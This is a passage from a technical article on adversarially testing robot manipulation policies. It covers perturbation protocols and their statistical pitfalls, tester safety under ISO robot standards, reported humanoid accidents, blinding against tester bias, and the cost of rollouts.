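| Permitted actions | Pull the cord in any direction, at any moment and as often as the tester likes, up to 20 N; move the loose mug anywhere inside a marked area |
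| Forbidden actions | Touching the robot, covering a camera, changing the instruction |
| Log | Video and robot data for every rollout, what the tester did, and why they chose it |
| Repeats | Try each new failure up to three more times, then look for a different one |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 90 minutes, however many failures the tester has found |

The permitted actions allow for the persistence people show in public. The log has to include the rollouts in which the robot recovered, so that the next tester knows what has been tried. A fair report of the session might read, "In 90 minutes and 55 rollouts, one experienced tester produced three failure modes, the first after 12 minutes."

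Sorting the notes from many sessions takes time. Atreya and colleagues used language models to summarise evaluators' comments and link each claim to videos. A vision-language model identified the same type of task as a human expert about 95% of the time. Recognising a type of task is easier than working out why a grasp failed, so people should still check the failure modes.

### Exploring first, then measuring

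The two protocols work best in sequence. A tester first improvises until they find a failure worth studying. The team then writes a script for that kind of perturbation and runs it on fresh trials, with the same policy version and new starting positions.

Counting the trials in which the tester discovered the failure saves time but inflates the estimated failure rate. Suppose the tester tries ten variants of the pull, five times each, and the policy's true failure rate is 30% for all of them. Some variants will look worse than others by chance, and the worst-looking one will fail in 62% of its five trials on average. Twenty fresh trials of that variant would average a 30% failure rate, and adding the original five would raise the combined average to 36%.

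In general, if variant $i$ has a true failure rate $f_i$ and produces $X_i$ failures in $n$ trials, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \frac{X_i}{n}\right] \geq \max_i f_i.$$

So the highest observed failure rate tends to overstate even the highest true rate. The error is small when one variant is much worse than the others, but the tester cannot tell whether this is the case without new trials.

Stopping at the first failure causes a similar problem. Suppose a tester repeats one perturbation until the robot fails on attempt $N$ and then reports a failure rate of $1/N$. For a true failure rate $f$, the average reported rate is

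$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \frac{-f \ln f}{1-f}.$$

A policy that fails 10% of the time would appear, on average, to fail 26% of the time.

Barreiros and colleagues used a version of this sequence. They informally tried many kinds of scene changes on earlier models, then chose which ones to test formally on the final models. They preferred changes that were easy to set up and avoided those that made the policies fail on many layouts. This is sensible for comparing policies, but it leaves out some of the most damaging changes, which a team looking for weaknesses should keep.

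The team also has to decide how broadly to define the failure. Suppose the tester found that the robot loses track of the mug after someone pulls it to the left with the handle facing the robot. A script that repeats only this arrangement measures a very specific weakness, but averaging results over every direction and handle angle may hide it. A good compromise is to vary both and plan in advance to report the suspicious combination separately.

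Sometimes the fresh trials produce no failures. The failure may be rarer than it seemed during the session, or the script may omit its cause, such as a second tug that the tester made without noticing. The team can check the second explanation by comparing the recorded forces and positions with those in the script.

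## Protecting the people near the robot

In a nominal trial, everyone can stand back once the robot starts. But a tester who slides a mug out from under a descending gripper to provoke behaviour that may be new has to put a hand where the gripper is about to close. The policy's training data probably contains few images of a hand in that position, so the robot's next movement is hard to predict. It might stop, follow the mug or close on the tester's fingers.

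A tester focused on the mug may also miss signs of danger. If the first grasp fails, the robot may try again just as the tester reaches in to reset the scene. A separate controller therefore has to limit the arm's speed and force, whatever actions the policy outputs.

Research teams have not always put safety first. Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, recalls in *Built for the Real World* that safety was "far from a priority" when it was a small academic team experimenting far from the public. That attitude is harder to defend in adversarial trials where a person is trying to take objects out of the robot's hands.

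### Which standards apply

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and its current edition dates from February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the whole installation, including the gripper, the layout and the people working nearby. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, Part 2 now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066, an older document on people and robots sharing a workspace. Part 1 also has a new class for very weak robots, with lighter requirements for their control systems.

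A laboratory test of a household robot does not fit neatly into this scheme. Part 1 of the standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), does not cover consumer products or service robots that the public can reach. A different standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots, including mobile robots that fetch and carry things in homes.

Robots that have to balance can also fall on someone when they stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Agility proposed a separate ISO standard for "dynamically stable industrial mobile manipulators", its technical term for robots like Digit. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the adaptation of key safety standards lags behind advances in the technology.

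The industrial standard is the best starting point for a test with an arm on a table, whatever the robot's eventual use. It protects people near a moving robot mainly by keeping them at a distance or making contact harmless.

### Keeping the tester at a distance

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure how far away a person is. The robot slows down as the person approaches and stops before they can touch it. The required distance has to cover everything that can move before the robot comes to rest. In slightly simplified form, the formula in ISO/TS 15066 is

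$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z,$$

where $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $T_r$ is the time the system takes to react, $T_s$ is the time the robot then takes to stop, and $B$ is the distance it travels while stopping. $C$ allows for how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it, and $Z$ allows for errors in the measured positions.

Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 s, and the robot stops in a further 0.3 s, travelling 0.15 m as it does so. Before the two allowances, they need

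$$1.6 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 \text{ m}.$$

If a scanner near the floor detects only the tester's legs, the allowance for an outstretched arm could add about 0.85 m, bringing the total to 1.74 m.

Slowing the robot down helps, but not enough for a hand to reach the mug safely. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the robot brakes equally hard at every speed.

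| Robot speed | Tester's travel | Robot's travel | Distance before allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.89 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.09 m | 0.49 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.31 m |

Most of the distance accounts for the tester's own movement toward the robot. A tester cannot pull a mug out of a gripper by hand from 31 cm away, so anyone relying on this protection needs a long tool or a remote device.

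The cord in the scripted grasp test would work well if it were long enough for the tester to stand two metres away. The tester should hold the cord so that it can slip free, and never wrap it around a hand, because the robot can pull on it too. A pole can push a mug sideways, but it is clumsier, and the arm can knock it back into the person holding it. Motorised sliders and second robot arms, which some researchers already use to move objects, keep people away entirely. None of these tools looks like a human hand to the robot's cameras, though putting a foam hand on the end of a pole is a cheap partial remedy.

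The monitoring system can also change the result of the test. If the arm slows down whenever the tester approaches, the policy has more time to respond to the perturbation. If the arm stops, a scorer may think the policy froze. The log should therefore show when the monitoring system intervened.

### Making contact harmless

Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch people but keeps the contact below set limits. The 2016 edition of ISO/TS 15066 limits the force on a clamped hand to 140 N, or twice that for a brief knock against a hand that is free to move away. The limit for a clamped face is 65 N. The standard also limits pressure, because a narrow edge hurts more than a padded surface at the same force.

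The specification treats a knock as a collision with a spring. If the part of the body has effective mass $m_h$ and stiffness $k$, and the robot has effective mass $m_r$, then at a relative speed $v$ the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \text{where } \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_h} + \frac{1}{m_r}.$$

The specification assigns a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 N/m. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kg moving at 1 m/s would hit a still hand with about 206 N, which is below the 280 N limit for brief contact. But a tester's hand is usually moving, and if it moves toward the arm at 0.5 m/s, the force rises to about 309 N and exceeds the limit. The same arm at 1 m/s would hit a person's chest with about 447 N, because the chest cannot move out of the way as easily. The limit for the chest is also 280 N, so a speed that is acceptable for a hand may be too fast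 for a tester who leans in.

Clamping is the greater danger in the mug test. When a tester slides the mug away as the gripper comes down, the gripper may trap their fingers against the table. The lower limit then applies, and the arm has to detect the contact and back off. The tester can reduce the risk by pushing the side of the mug with a short stick.

Even if an arm's force is limited, its gripper may be too strong to be safe. The Robotiq 2F-85, a common gripper, can squeeze with up to about 235 N. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) has a separate clause on grippers and other tools at the end of the arm, including their shape and surfaces. When the robot is handling a plastic mug, testers can set the grip force much lower and check it with a gauge. A knife can injure someone even when the arm's force is limited, so test objects should be blunt, light and cool.

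### When stopping is dangerous

The simplest emergency stop cuts power to the motors at once. Brakes then usually hold the arm's joints in place, but the gripper may drop what it is holding. A vacuum gripper can lose suction, and fingers that need air pressure to stay shut can open. A pan that falls one metre onto someone's foot hits it at 4.4 m/s.

The brakes can cause harm too. If the arm has pinned a tester's hand against the table, a stop that locks the joints will keep the hand trapped. Before the first trial, the team should practise freeing a trapped dummy hand with the power off.

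A humanoid needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power suddenly can make it fall. As a rough guide, the top of a rigid pole 1.3 m tall that topples from vertical hits the floor at about 6 m/s. Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit therefore uses a Category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down and then cuts the power. According to Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the power stays on until the robot can stop without falling over. However, the robot can still move briefly after someone presses the stop button.

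Humanoids also fall when nobody has stopped them. In October 2026, Unitree's H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a company event, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). During manipulation tests, a slack overhead tether can catch a falling humanoid without supporting its weight the rest of the time.

Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes Agility's newest robot, Digit 5, which continuously monitors for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. In a company video, it drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. This seems sensible, because a robot that is already low has less far to fall. But it depends on the robot recognising the person, which McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* describes as the first step in making a humanoid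 safe without a fence. A team that wants to test how Digit 5 reacts when someone takes its box would have to do so from outside the detection range. Otherwise, the team would mostly be testing how the robot crouches when it detects a person.

### Two accidents in 2026

A video that spread in early June 2026 shows a Unitree G1 humanoid kicking a small boy in the stomach during a martial arts show in Xinjiang, in north-west China. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), citing the Yonhap news agency, reports that the boy leaned in close during a spinning kick. He doubled over in pain but was not seriously injured, according to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026). In *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), the Russian state outlet RT en Español adds that the boy's parents said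 staff were operating the robot and did not help him afterwards. Lim says such shows use programmed moves, so staff may have started a preset routine.

Lim puts the robot's kicking force at about 100 newtons, while Prada cites a joint torque of over 100 newton metres. One figure may be a garbled version of the other. Neither gives the force of the kick's impact, which depends on the foot's speed and how much of the leg's mass was moving with it.

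Lim also mentions a G1 whose swinging arm injured a child during a dance in March. In both cases, a barrier placed farther away than the robot could kick, swing or fall would have protected the children, even if the robot could not detect them.

The other accident happened during a test on 7 September, when a humanoid in Shaoxing kicked the controller out of its operator's hand, according to RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026). The operator dodged a second kick and was unhurt. The developers blamed faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor.

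Reports differ on who made the robot. iefimerida.gr's *Ρομπότ εκτός ελέγχου ρίχνει κλωτσιές σε μηχανικό σε δοκιμαστική λειτουργία* (2026), apparently about the same incident, names Unitree. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) says researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed it. Both could be right if the researchers were using a Unitree machine. If the remote was the only way to stop the robot, the first kick left the engineer with no way to stop it.

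### Operators and speed limits

In an adversarial test, the safety operator should have no other job. They should stand out of the robot's reach with a clear view of the tester's hands, and the robot should stop safely if it loses its connection to their controller. An enabling device is a good choice for a robot arm. The arm moves only while the operator holds the device's switch in a middle position, and it stops if they let go or clench their hand in alarm. The tester also needs a hands-free way to stop the robot, such as a foot pedal.

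Even an alert operator is too slow to prevent most collisions with a hand. Suppose the operator takes 0.25 s to react and the robot has the reaction and stopping times from the separation example. At 1 m/s, the arm travels half a metre before it stops: 0.25 m before the operator presses the button, another 0.10 m before the system responds and 0.15 m while braking. The operator can prevent a second blow or cut short a long squeeze, but only automatic limits can make the first contact harmless.

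Teams should also raise the speed in stages, starting again with each new version of the policy. This is one possible sequence for a force-limited arm:

| Stage | Speed limit | Who or what interferes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 m/s | Nobody |
| 2 | 0.25 m/s | Foam hand on a pole |
| 3 | Full speed | Foam hand on a pole |
| 4 | 0.25 m/s | Tester's hand |
| 5 | Highest speed at which measured contact forces stay within the limits | Tester's hand |

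The team might require 20 rollouts without a dangerous movement before each new stage. That would catch common problems but not rare ones. A policy that moves dangerously in 14% of rollouts still has about a 5% chance of completing all 20 safely. The force limits therefore have to stay in place even after the policy has passed every stage.

Results at low speed may not apply at full speed, where the policy could do better or worse. A slow arm gives the policy more chances to take a new image before the gripper reaches the mug. But if the controller slows the arm by stretching each action chunk, the robot takes longer to respond. At a quarter of the speed, the 0.5 s of actions in the earlier example last 2 s, and the worst-case delay rises from 0.6 s to 2.1 s. Testers should report the speed limit with each result and avoid combining results from different stages.

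### Testers from outside the team

Engineers who built the robot know how it moves and can judge some of the risk themselves. A team might recruit newcomers to imitate customers in a shop. Their inexperience makes them useful as testers but also puts them in more danger, because they cannot make the same judgments.

University research on how outside volunteers behave around a robot normally needs approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States. Companies may have no equivalent legal duty, but they can ask an independent committee to review their plans. The reviewers need the measured contact forces, the stopping distance and the plan for an injury, because a general assurance that the robot is "collaborative" gives them very little information.

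Consent has to cover what the robot might do as well as what the tester will do. Volunteers should know that the team expects the robot to fail, that it may move suddenly, and that they can leave at any time without losing their payment. They should practise stopping the robot before the first trial. To get natural reactions, a team can avoid telling volunteers which weakness it is looking for, but it should still warn them of any physical danger.

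Children need a parent's permission to take part and should also agree themselves. Adults can act out much of the repeated grabbing and blocking that field studies describe children doing, so that no child has to be beside the arm. This loses some realism, but the first trials of an unfamiliar policy are a poor time to involve children for the sake of realism.

Tests in public places also involve people who never agreed to take part. Nguyen and colleagues ran their trials in places such as libraries, parks and food courts, and blurred faces in the recordings. Blurring protects privacy, but passers-by also need a barrier or someone to keep them out of the robot's reach, especially if they see a tester taking things from the robot and decide to join in.

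### Vetting policies and stopping trials

In their network for comparing policies, Atreya and colleagues try to catch dangerous policies before ordinary evaluators run them. They first check that a newly submitted policy accepts inputs and returns outputs in the expected format. A specially trained evaluator then runs it on a few scenes and tasks. Only policies that pass both checks join the pool.

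This is a sensible minimum, but its stated purpose is to protect the hardware. A robot that moves gently when nobody interferes may lunge when someone covers a camera. Vetting for an adversarial test should therefore include the planned perturbations, applied with a tool. The people who submit policies run them on their own servers, so they could change a policy after it has passed. Evaluators could guard against this by requiring a fixed version and repeating the checks after every update.

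Some dangerous behaviour will appear only after testing has begun, as it did in two series of trials that Nguyen and colleagues halted. They stopped LingBot-VLA v2 after one of 25 trials on a two-armed drawer task, and GR00T N1.7 after nine of 25 on a microwave task. They counted the missing trials as zero, so the results list a success rate of 0.0% with a standard error of 0.0 for both series, as if all 25 trials in each had failed.

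The evidence is weak. With a uniform prior, one failure in one trial gives a 95% credible interval of about 1% to 84% for the success rate, and nine failures in nine trials give an interval from just above zero to 31%. The next table shows how the missing trials affect each policy's average success over the five two-armed tasks.

| Policy | Average as reported | Without the halted task | If every missing trial had succeeded |
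|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 30.4% | 38.0% | 49.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 20.0% | 25.0% | 32.8% |

Leaving out the halted tasks does not change the order of the five policies. The values in the last column are implausible for policies that had just behaved dangerously, but they are the most extreme values the data cannot rule out. GR00T N1.7 could in principle have exceeded LingBot-VLA v2's reported average, and LingBot-VLA v2 could have matched MolmoAct2's average of 49.6%.

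Scoring the missing trials as zero is a reasonable way to measure how much work a policy would complete when operators withdraw it for dangerous behaviour. It also removes any advantage from being stopped early. But it estimates the policy's skill poorly, because a robot that might have closed the drawer in half its trials gets the same score as one that never could.

Safety stops distort adversarial tests more than other tests, because stops are most likely under the harshest perturbations. Suppose a script has 20 gentle pulls and 20 hard ones. The robot recovers from 16 of the gentle pulls, then moves so dangerously after two hard pulls that the operator ends the series. Leaving out the 18 missing trials gives a recovery rate of 73%, while scoring them as failures gives 40%. It is more informative to report 16 recoveries from 20 gentle pulls, none from two hard pulls, and 18 hard pulls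 not run for safety reasons.

If only the tester was in danger, the team can often finish the series with a remote device and nobody within the robot's reach. It should report those trials separately because the robot no longer had a person in front of it. The team also needs to decide before testing what will end a series, such as one contact above the force limit, and apply the same rule to every policy. Otherwise, a cautious operator could make one policy look worse than another by stopping it sooner.

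## Tester bias, adaptation and blinding

An evaluator can make one policy look worse than another by stopping its trials sooner. In a trial without interference, a biased evaluator can influence only the starting scene, when the trial ends and the score. An adversarial tester also decides how hard, how late and how cleverly to interfere, and so has many more ways to bias the comparison unintentionally.

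### How a tester can favour one policy

Suppose a tester built policy A and expects it to beat policy B. As in the earlier example, both policies fail 10% of the time when the tester slides the mug early in the approach and 60% of the time when the tester slides it late. Waiting a fraction of a second longer with B could be enough to make the slide late in 70% of B's trials, compared with 50% of A's. A would then fail 35% of the time and B 45%.

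The choice of starting scene can greatly change a policy's measured success rate. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues tested policies on a robot that tried to fold a shirt from five starting layouts, five times each. One policy succeeded in all 15 trials on three of the layouts but in only three of ten on the other two. A tester who knew which layouts were easy could have made this policy score 100% or 30% by choosing which ones to use. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the people who record demonstrations do not also evaluate the policy, because they know how to arrange the scene for success.

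A tester can also be more patient or more lenient with a policy they favour. Toyota's mug-turning results depended heavily on the time limit, so a little extra patience could easily decide a comparison. Leniency matters most when the success criterion is vague. Three of the researchers behind *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate with the empty cup and then tip it over on the table. Two of them judged the trial a failure and one a success. They now advise that the person who designed the behaviour write detailed criteria and that someone else apply them, because a second person is more likely to notice gaps in the criteria.

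A team may also stop a series when its favourite is ahead. If two policies are equally good and the team tests for a difference five times at evenly spaced points, using the 5% significance level each time, it will wrongly find one about 14% of the time. Barreiros and colleagues at Toyota used a sequential test instead, which compares paired results one by one and keeps the chance of a false winner at or below 5%.

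Tiredness and learning change a tester's behaviour over a session. A tired tester may pull more weakly or miss a cue, and some people stop trying to make the robot fail. One participant in a grasping experiment began helping it. Tiredness will often make the policies tested last look better, while learning makes them look worse, and there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

### Why the order of testing matters

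Suppose policies A and B are equally good, and a tester runs 40 trials on A in the morning and 40 on B in the afternoon. In the morning, the tester makes the robot fail 30% of the time. By the afternoon, the tester has learned to slide the mug just as the robot's fingers start to close, and the robot fails 50% of the time.

| Order of trials | Expected failures of A | Expected failures of B |
|---|---|---|
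| All of A, then all of B | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| All of B, then all of A | 20 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| 20 of each in each half | 16 of 40 | 16 of 40 |

Running more trials makes this problem worse because it would make the team more confident in the wrong conclusion. With 40 trials per policy, the expected difference falls just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.07). With 100 trials per policy and the same two failure rates, p is about 0.004.

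Interleaving the policies gives each an equal share of the trials run before and after the tester gains experience. It also protects against changes unrelated to the tester. After Kress-Gazit and colleagues reorganised their laboratory, a shirt-folding policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials on four layouts failed all eight new trials on the same layouts. Four of these failures were on layouts where it had never failed before. If the team had tested one policy before the reorganisation and another after it, they might have blamed the second policy for the worse results.

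The order of trials should be balanced as well as random. If a team shuffles all 80 trials together, there is about a 12% chance that at least 24 of a policy's 40 trials will land in the same half of the session. With a 24–16 split, the two equal policies would have expected failure rates of 38% and 42%. Running each policy once on every starting scene, in random order, largely prevents this imbalance.

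Even perfect interleaving doesn't help if the tester learns more about one policy than the other. Suppose each policy has one serious weakness, and the tester has a trick that exploits each:

| | Trick discovered on A | Trick discovered on B |
|---|---|---|
| A's failure rate | 60% | 20% |
| B's failure rate | 20% | 60% |

The policies are equally robust overall, but a tester who has found only the first trick and uses it on both will make A fail three times as often as B. Interleaving also does not correct for a tester's expectations, so the tester should not know which policy is running.

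### Hiding which policy is running

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota team used the random order described earlier and blinded the evaluator to which policy was running. The evaluator answered yes/no questions about the robot's progress and mistakes while watching, and the team later corrected five rollouts whose recorded result conflicted with these answers. Because the same person ran and scored each rollout, fair scoring depended heavily on the blinding.

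Toyota still tests this way. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (Xu, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used the method for 1,250 physical rollouts on five two-armed tasks. Its claim that the method "eliminates operator bias" is too strong, because hiding a policy's name prevents bias only as long as the operator cannot work out which policy it is. Its other claim, that random order spreads changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention about equally over the policies, is better founded.

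Kim and colleagues compared their five versions of π0.5 blind and in rotating order. However, they tested three versions in the original sittings and mostly ran the other two later, on the same saved layouts, so all five ran together in only three of the 28 blocks. The main comparison, between the preferred version and the baseline, is therefore well protected against changes over time, but comparisons with the two versions added later are not.

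Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, introduced a method for larger sets of policies in February 2026, the Grouped Blind Ensemble Protocol:

1. Divide the policies at random into groups, typically of four to eight.
2. For each task, give every policy in a group an alias, and put the same number of trials for each alias into a shuffled queue.
3. Let the computer start the next policy in the queue while the operator runs the trial and records success or failure.
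4. Give the operator a break before the next group.
5. Match the aliases to the policies after all the trials.

Wang and colleagues say their procedure separates running a policy from judging the outcome, but in their step-by-step description the operator does both. A team that wants to separate the two tasks would have to add a second person.

Testing in groups also brings back part of the order problem, because a tester who improves during the day will be harder on the later groups. Random assignment keeps the team from choosing which policies go later, but those policies still face harder testing. Including one reference policy in every group would show how much the conditions had changed between groups. The breaks may also be too rare. With ten trials per policy on each task, as in the study's own experiments, an operator would run 40 to 80 rollouts between scheduled breaks.

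### Blind comparisons across seven institutions

For *RoboArena*, evaluators at seven institutions made 612 blind comparisons. A central server chose two policies at random and gave the evaluator only the network addresses of the computers running them. Evaluators chose the scene and task, but they couldn't pick a task to suit a particular policy as long as the policies stayed anonymous. They also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 612 × 7 = 4,284 rollouts.

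The server addresses could reveal which policy is being tested. People who host their own policies can earn comparisons for them by evaluating other people's, so an evaluator might recognise their own laboratory's server and have a reason to favour its policy. Sending all the traffic through the central server would prevent this.

To turn preferences into a ranking, Atreya and colleagues started from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability $\theta$:

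$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If A's ability is 1 higher than B's, A should win 73% of the time. This model ignores the task, although even very unequal policies will usually get the same result on a task that is trivial or nearly impossible. The researchers therefore assumed that tasks fall into hidden groups. A share $\nu_t$ of tasks belongs to group $t$, which has difficulty $\tau_t$, and an offset $\psi_{A,t}$ allows policy A to be unusually good or bad at that group. Then

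$$q_{A,t} = \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t), \qquad P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_t \nu_t \, q_{A,t}\,(1 - q_{B,t}).$$

A wins when it solves the task and B does not. With abilities of 1 and 0 and no offsets, only A succeeds in 39% of comparisons at a difficulty of 0.5, and only B in 14%. On either a very easy task (difficulty −3) or a very hard one (difficulty 4), only A succeeds in 5% of comparisons and only B in 2%, so such tasks provide little evidence about which policy is better.

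An algorithm infers the groups from the pattern of wins and losses. With the default of 60 groups, it has to estimate more than 500 numbers from 612 comparisons, so it includes a penalty that pulls the abilities and offsets towards zero. Its ranking still came closer to the reference ranking than the standard Bradley–Terry model's did. This check is not fully independent, because the reference ranking uses progress scores from the same evaluators, and a bias they share could affect both.

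Atreya and colleagues have not tested how well the system withstands dishonest evaluators, such as people who enter random preferences. Random preferences would probably do less damage than partisan ones. If 20% of preferences are random, a policy that would win 70% of its comparisons under honest evaluation will win 66% and stay ahead. But suppose some evaluators recognise their own policy and always prefer it. If they judge 10% of its comparisons, a policy that would otherwise win 50% will win 55% and rank above equally good policies.

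### Recognising a policy by its movements

An anonymous label is not much use if the robot's movements identify the policy. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, every version that used one type of action jittered in place on the physical robot and never completed a task. An operator who had seen this once could recognise it within seconds. Differences are usually subtler, but evaluators still notice them. In *RoboArena*, they described some policies as sluggish and others as decisive, and their preferences disagreed with their progress scores in 11% of comparisons.

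Testers' ability to recognize the policy is a bigger problem in adversarial tests than in nominal trials. In a nominal trial, an evaluator can start the robot, look away and judge the final scene. A tester who times a push by eye has to watch the robot's approach, and may identify the policy from it before deciding how hard to push.

Teams can check how well the blinding works by showing the tester recordings that end just before the perturbation and asking which of two policies is running. A tester who is guessing will get about 20 out of 40 recordings right, and has only about a 0.1% chance of getting 30 or more. The recordings should stop before the outcome because a tester who expects policy A to win will guess A whenever the robot recovers. If A really is better, those guesses will often be right even if the tester never recognised A's movements.

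### How large observer bias is in medicine

Medical researchers have measured how knowing which treatment a patient received affects assessors' ratings. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. Most outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

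On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's odds ratio by 36%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 57%. If the same bias applied to two policies that both fail 40% of the time, the favoured one would appear to fail 30% of the time. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors among patients who received the new treatment, and 18% fewer in the control groups.

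A few biased judgements were enough to produce this effect, since reclassifying 3% of patients in the median trial would have removed it. In a comparison of two policies with 50 rollouts each, 3% is three rollouts, enough to change one policy's success rate by 6 percentage points. Toyota's scorers disagreed about success in a similar share of rollouts. Such errors can decide a comparison if they all favour one policy, but they do little harm if they affect all policies equally.

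Scores with many levels, such as *RoboArena*'s progress score, may leave even more room for bias. In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013) found that unblinded assessors exaggerated effects by 68% in 16 trials with subjective rating scales, though the confidence interval is very wide, from 14% to 230%.

The medical evidence is mixed. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) found almost no effect from lack of blinding when it combined objective and subjective outcomes, which makes sense if the bias mostly affects judgement calls. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) found none in 858 trials, even for subjective harms. Both compared blinded trials with unblinded ones, which may differ in other ways too. *The impact of blinding on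 trial results* (2023) rates the certainty of such evidence as low and that of comparisons within the same trial as moderate. The two reviews by Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore deserve more weight, at least for outcomes that require judgement.

One analysis in the study of medication harms is a reason for caution in adversarial testing. Knowledge of the treatment made no difference when only the assessors had it, but trials in which doctors and other care providers knew the treatment had a ratio of odds ratios of 0.68, where 1 would mean no difference. A tester is more like a care provider than an assessor, because the tester both acts on the robot and observes it. The analogy is loose, since reports of side effects also depend on what patients say.

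The robotics groups described above designed their blind trials to prevent observer bias, not to measure it, so the trials provide no equivalent of the 36% figure. Measuring a scorer's bias would take little work, because two groups could score the same recordings, one with the policies' names and one without. Measuring a tester's bias would require new trials in which only half of the testers know which policy is running.

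### Limiting the tester's choices

According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials* (2021), no analysis can reliably correct this kind of bias once it is in the data, so it is better to prevent it. The simplest step is to have someone other than the tester score the rollouts. For many tasks, the scorer can judge success from a photograph of the final scene, which hides how the robot moved. Counting retries or dangerous movements still requires video. A separate scorer prevents lenient scoring but does not stop the tester from testing one policy harder than another.

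Cues from a computer remove more of the tester's discretion. In the scripted test with the cord, the tester pulls when a tone sounds, in a direction taken from a random list, and so does not need to see the robot. They could stand behind a screen while the safety operator watches the arm. Blinding would then be almost as strong as in a nominal trial, although the tester might still recognise a policy by the sound of the motors. A screen would not work for perturbations that the tester has to aim, such as placing a mug beside the gripper by hand.

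When the tester does have to watch, the team can look for bias in the measurements. If the average pull was 19 N for one policy and 15 N for the other, or came 0.2 s later after the tone with one policy than with the other, the policies did not face the same test. The team should check this before anyone reveals which policy was which, so that the results don't influence which differences the team considers important.

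Giving every policy the same list of perturbations is the strongest of these remedies when comparing policies. A team could add a matched perturbation to each block of Kim and colleagues' design. But if the team wrote the list after exploring only policy A, it will be full of perturbations that exploit A's weaknesses, and policy B will have an unfair advantage even if the trials are perfectly blind.

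### Equal adaptation for each policy

When the goal is to discover failures, fixed lists and blind testers defeat the purpose of adversarial testing, because people are useful as testers when they can notice a weakness and go after it. The tester should know which policy is running, study its earlier failures and return to whatever caused them. Disliking the policy may even help, by making the tester search harder.

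A comparison in which testers adapt to the policies is fair only if they spend the same amount of time attacking each one. A policy that faces 90 minutes of determined attack will usually show more failure modes than an equally good one that faces 20. Order also matters, so one tester could explore A and then B while another explores B and then A, which gives each policy one new tester and one with some practice. Testers also differ in skill, so a comparison with only two of them still depends heavily on who they are.

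The team also has to decide whether equal effort means equal time or an equal number of rollouts. A slow policy completes fewer rollouts in 90 minutes, so the tester has fewer chances to learn. Counting rollouts seems fairer for comparing robustness.

After the exploration, the team can pool the tricks that worked on either policy and try all of them on both, in fresh, blind and interleaved trials. In the earlier example with two tricks, both policies would then fail 40% of the time, which is the correct result. If the tester found A's weakness but not B's, A would still look worse. This is partly fair, because a weakness that is hard to find is less likely to cause trouble during a short encounter in a shop. This reason is weaker in a home, where a child has months to find the weakness.

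## Cost, throughput and statistical power

A comparison with too few rollouts is inconclusive, even if it is fair. Interference makes each rollout more expensive, so teams are tempted to run fewer, even though trials with interference need more.

### What a perturbed rollout costs

Published figures mostly give time rather than money, and they come from trials without interference. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that one evaluation of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, took more than 100 hours of labour for just over 2,500 rollouts, or about 2.4 minutes each for resetting the scene, running the policy and recording the result. For a simple drawer task, the paper estimates that a person would need about 16 hours for 850 rollouts, or about 68 seconds each.

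The table extends the 2.4-minute figure to a test like the scripted mug pull. The split between the steps and all the figures for perturbed rollouts are assumptions. The tester and the safety operator are present for the perturbed rollout, and a third person scores the video later.

| Cost | Nominal rollout, one person | Perturbed rollout | Labour for perturbed rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of setup | 0.4 min | 0.8 min × 2 people | 1.6 min |
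| Execution | 0.5 min | 0.8 min × 2 people | 1.6 min |
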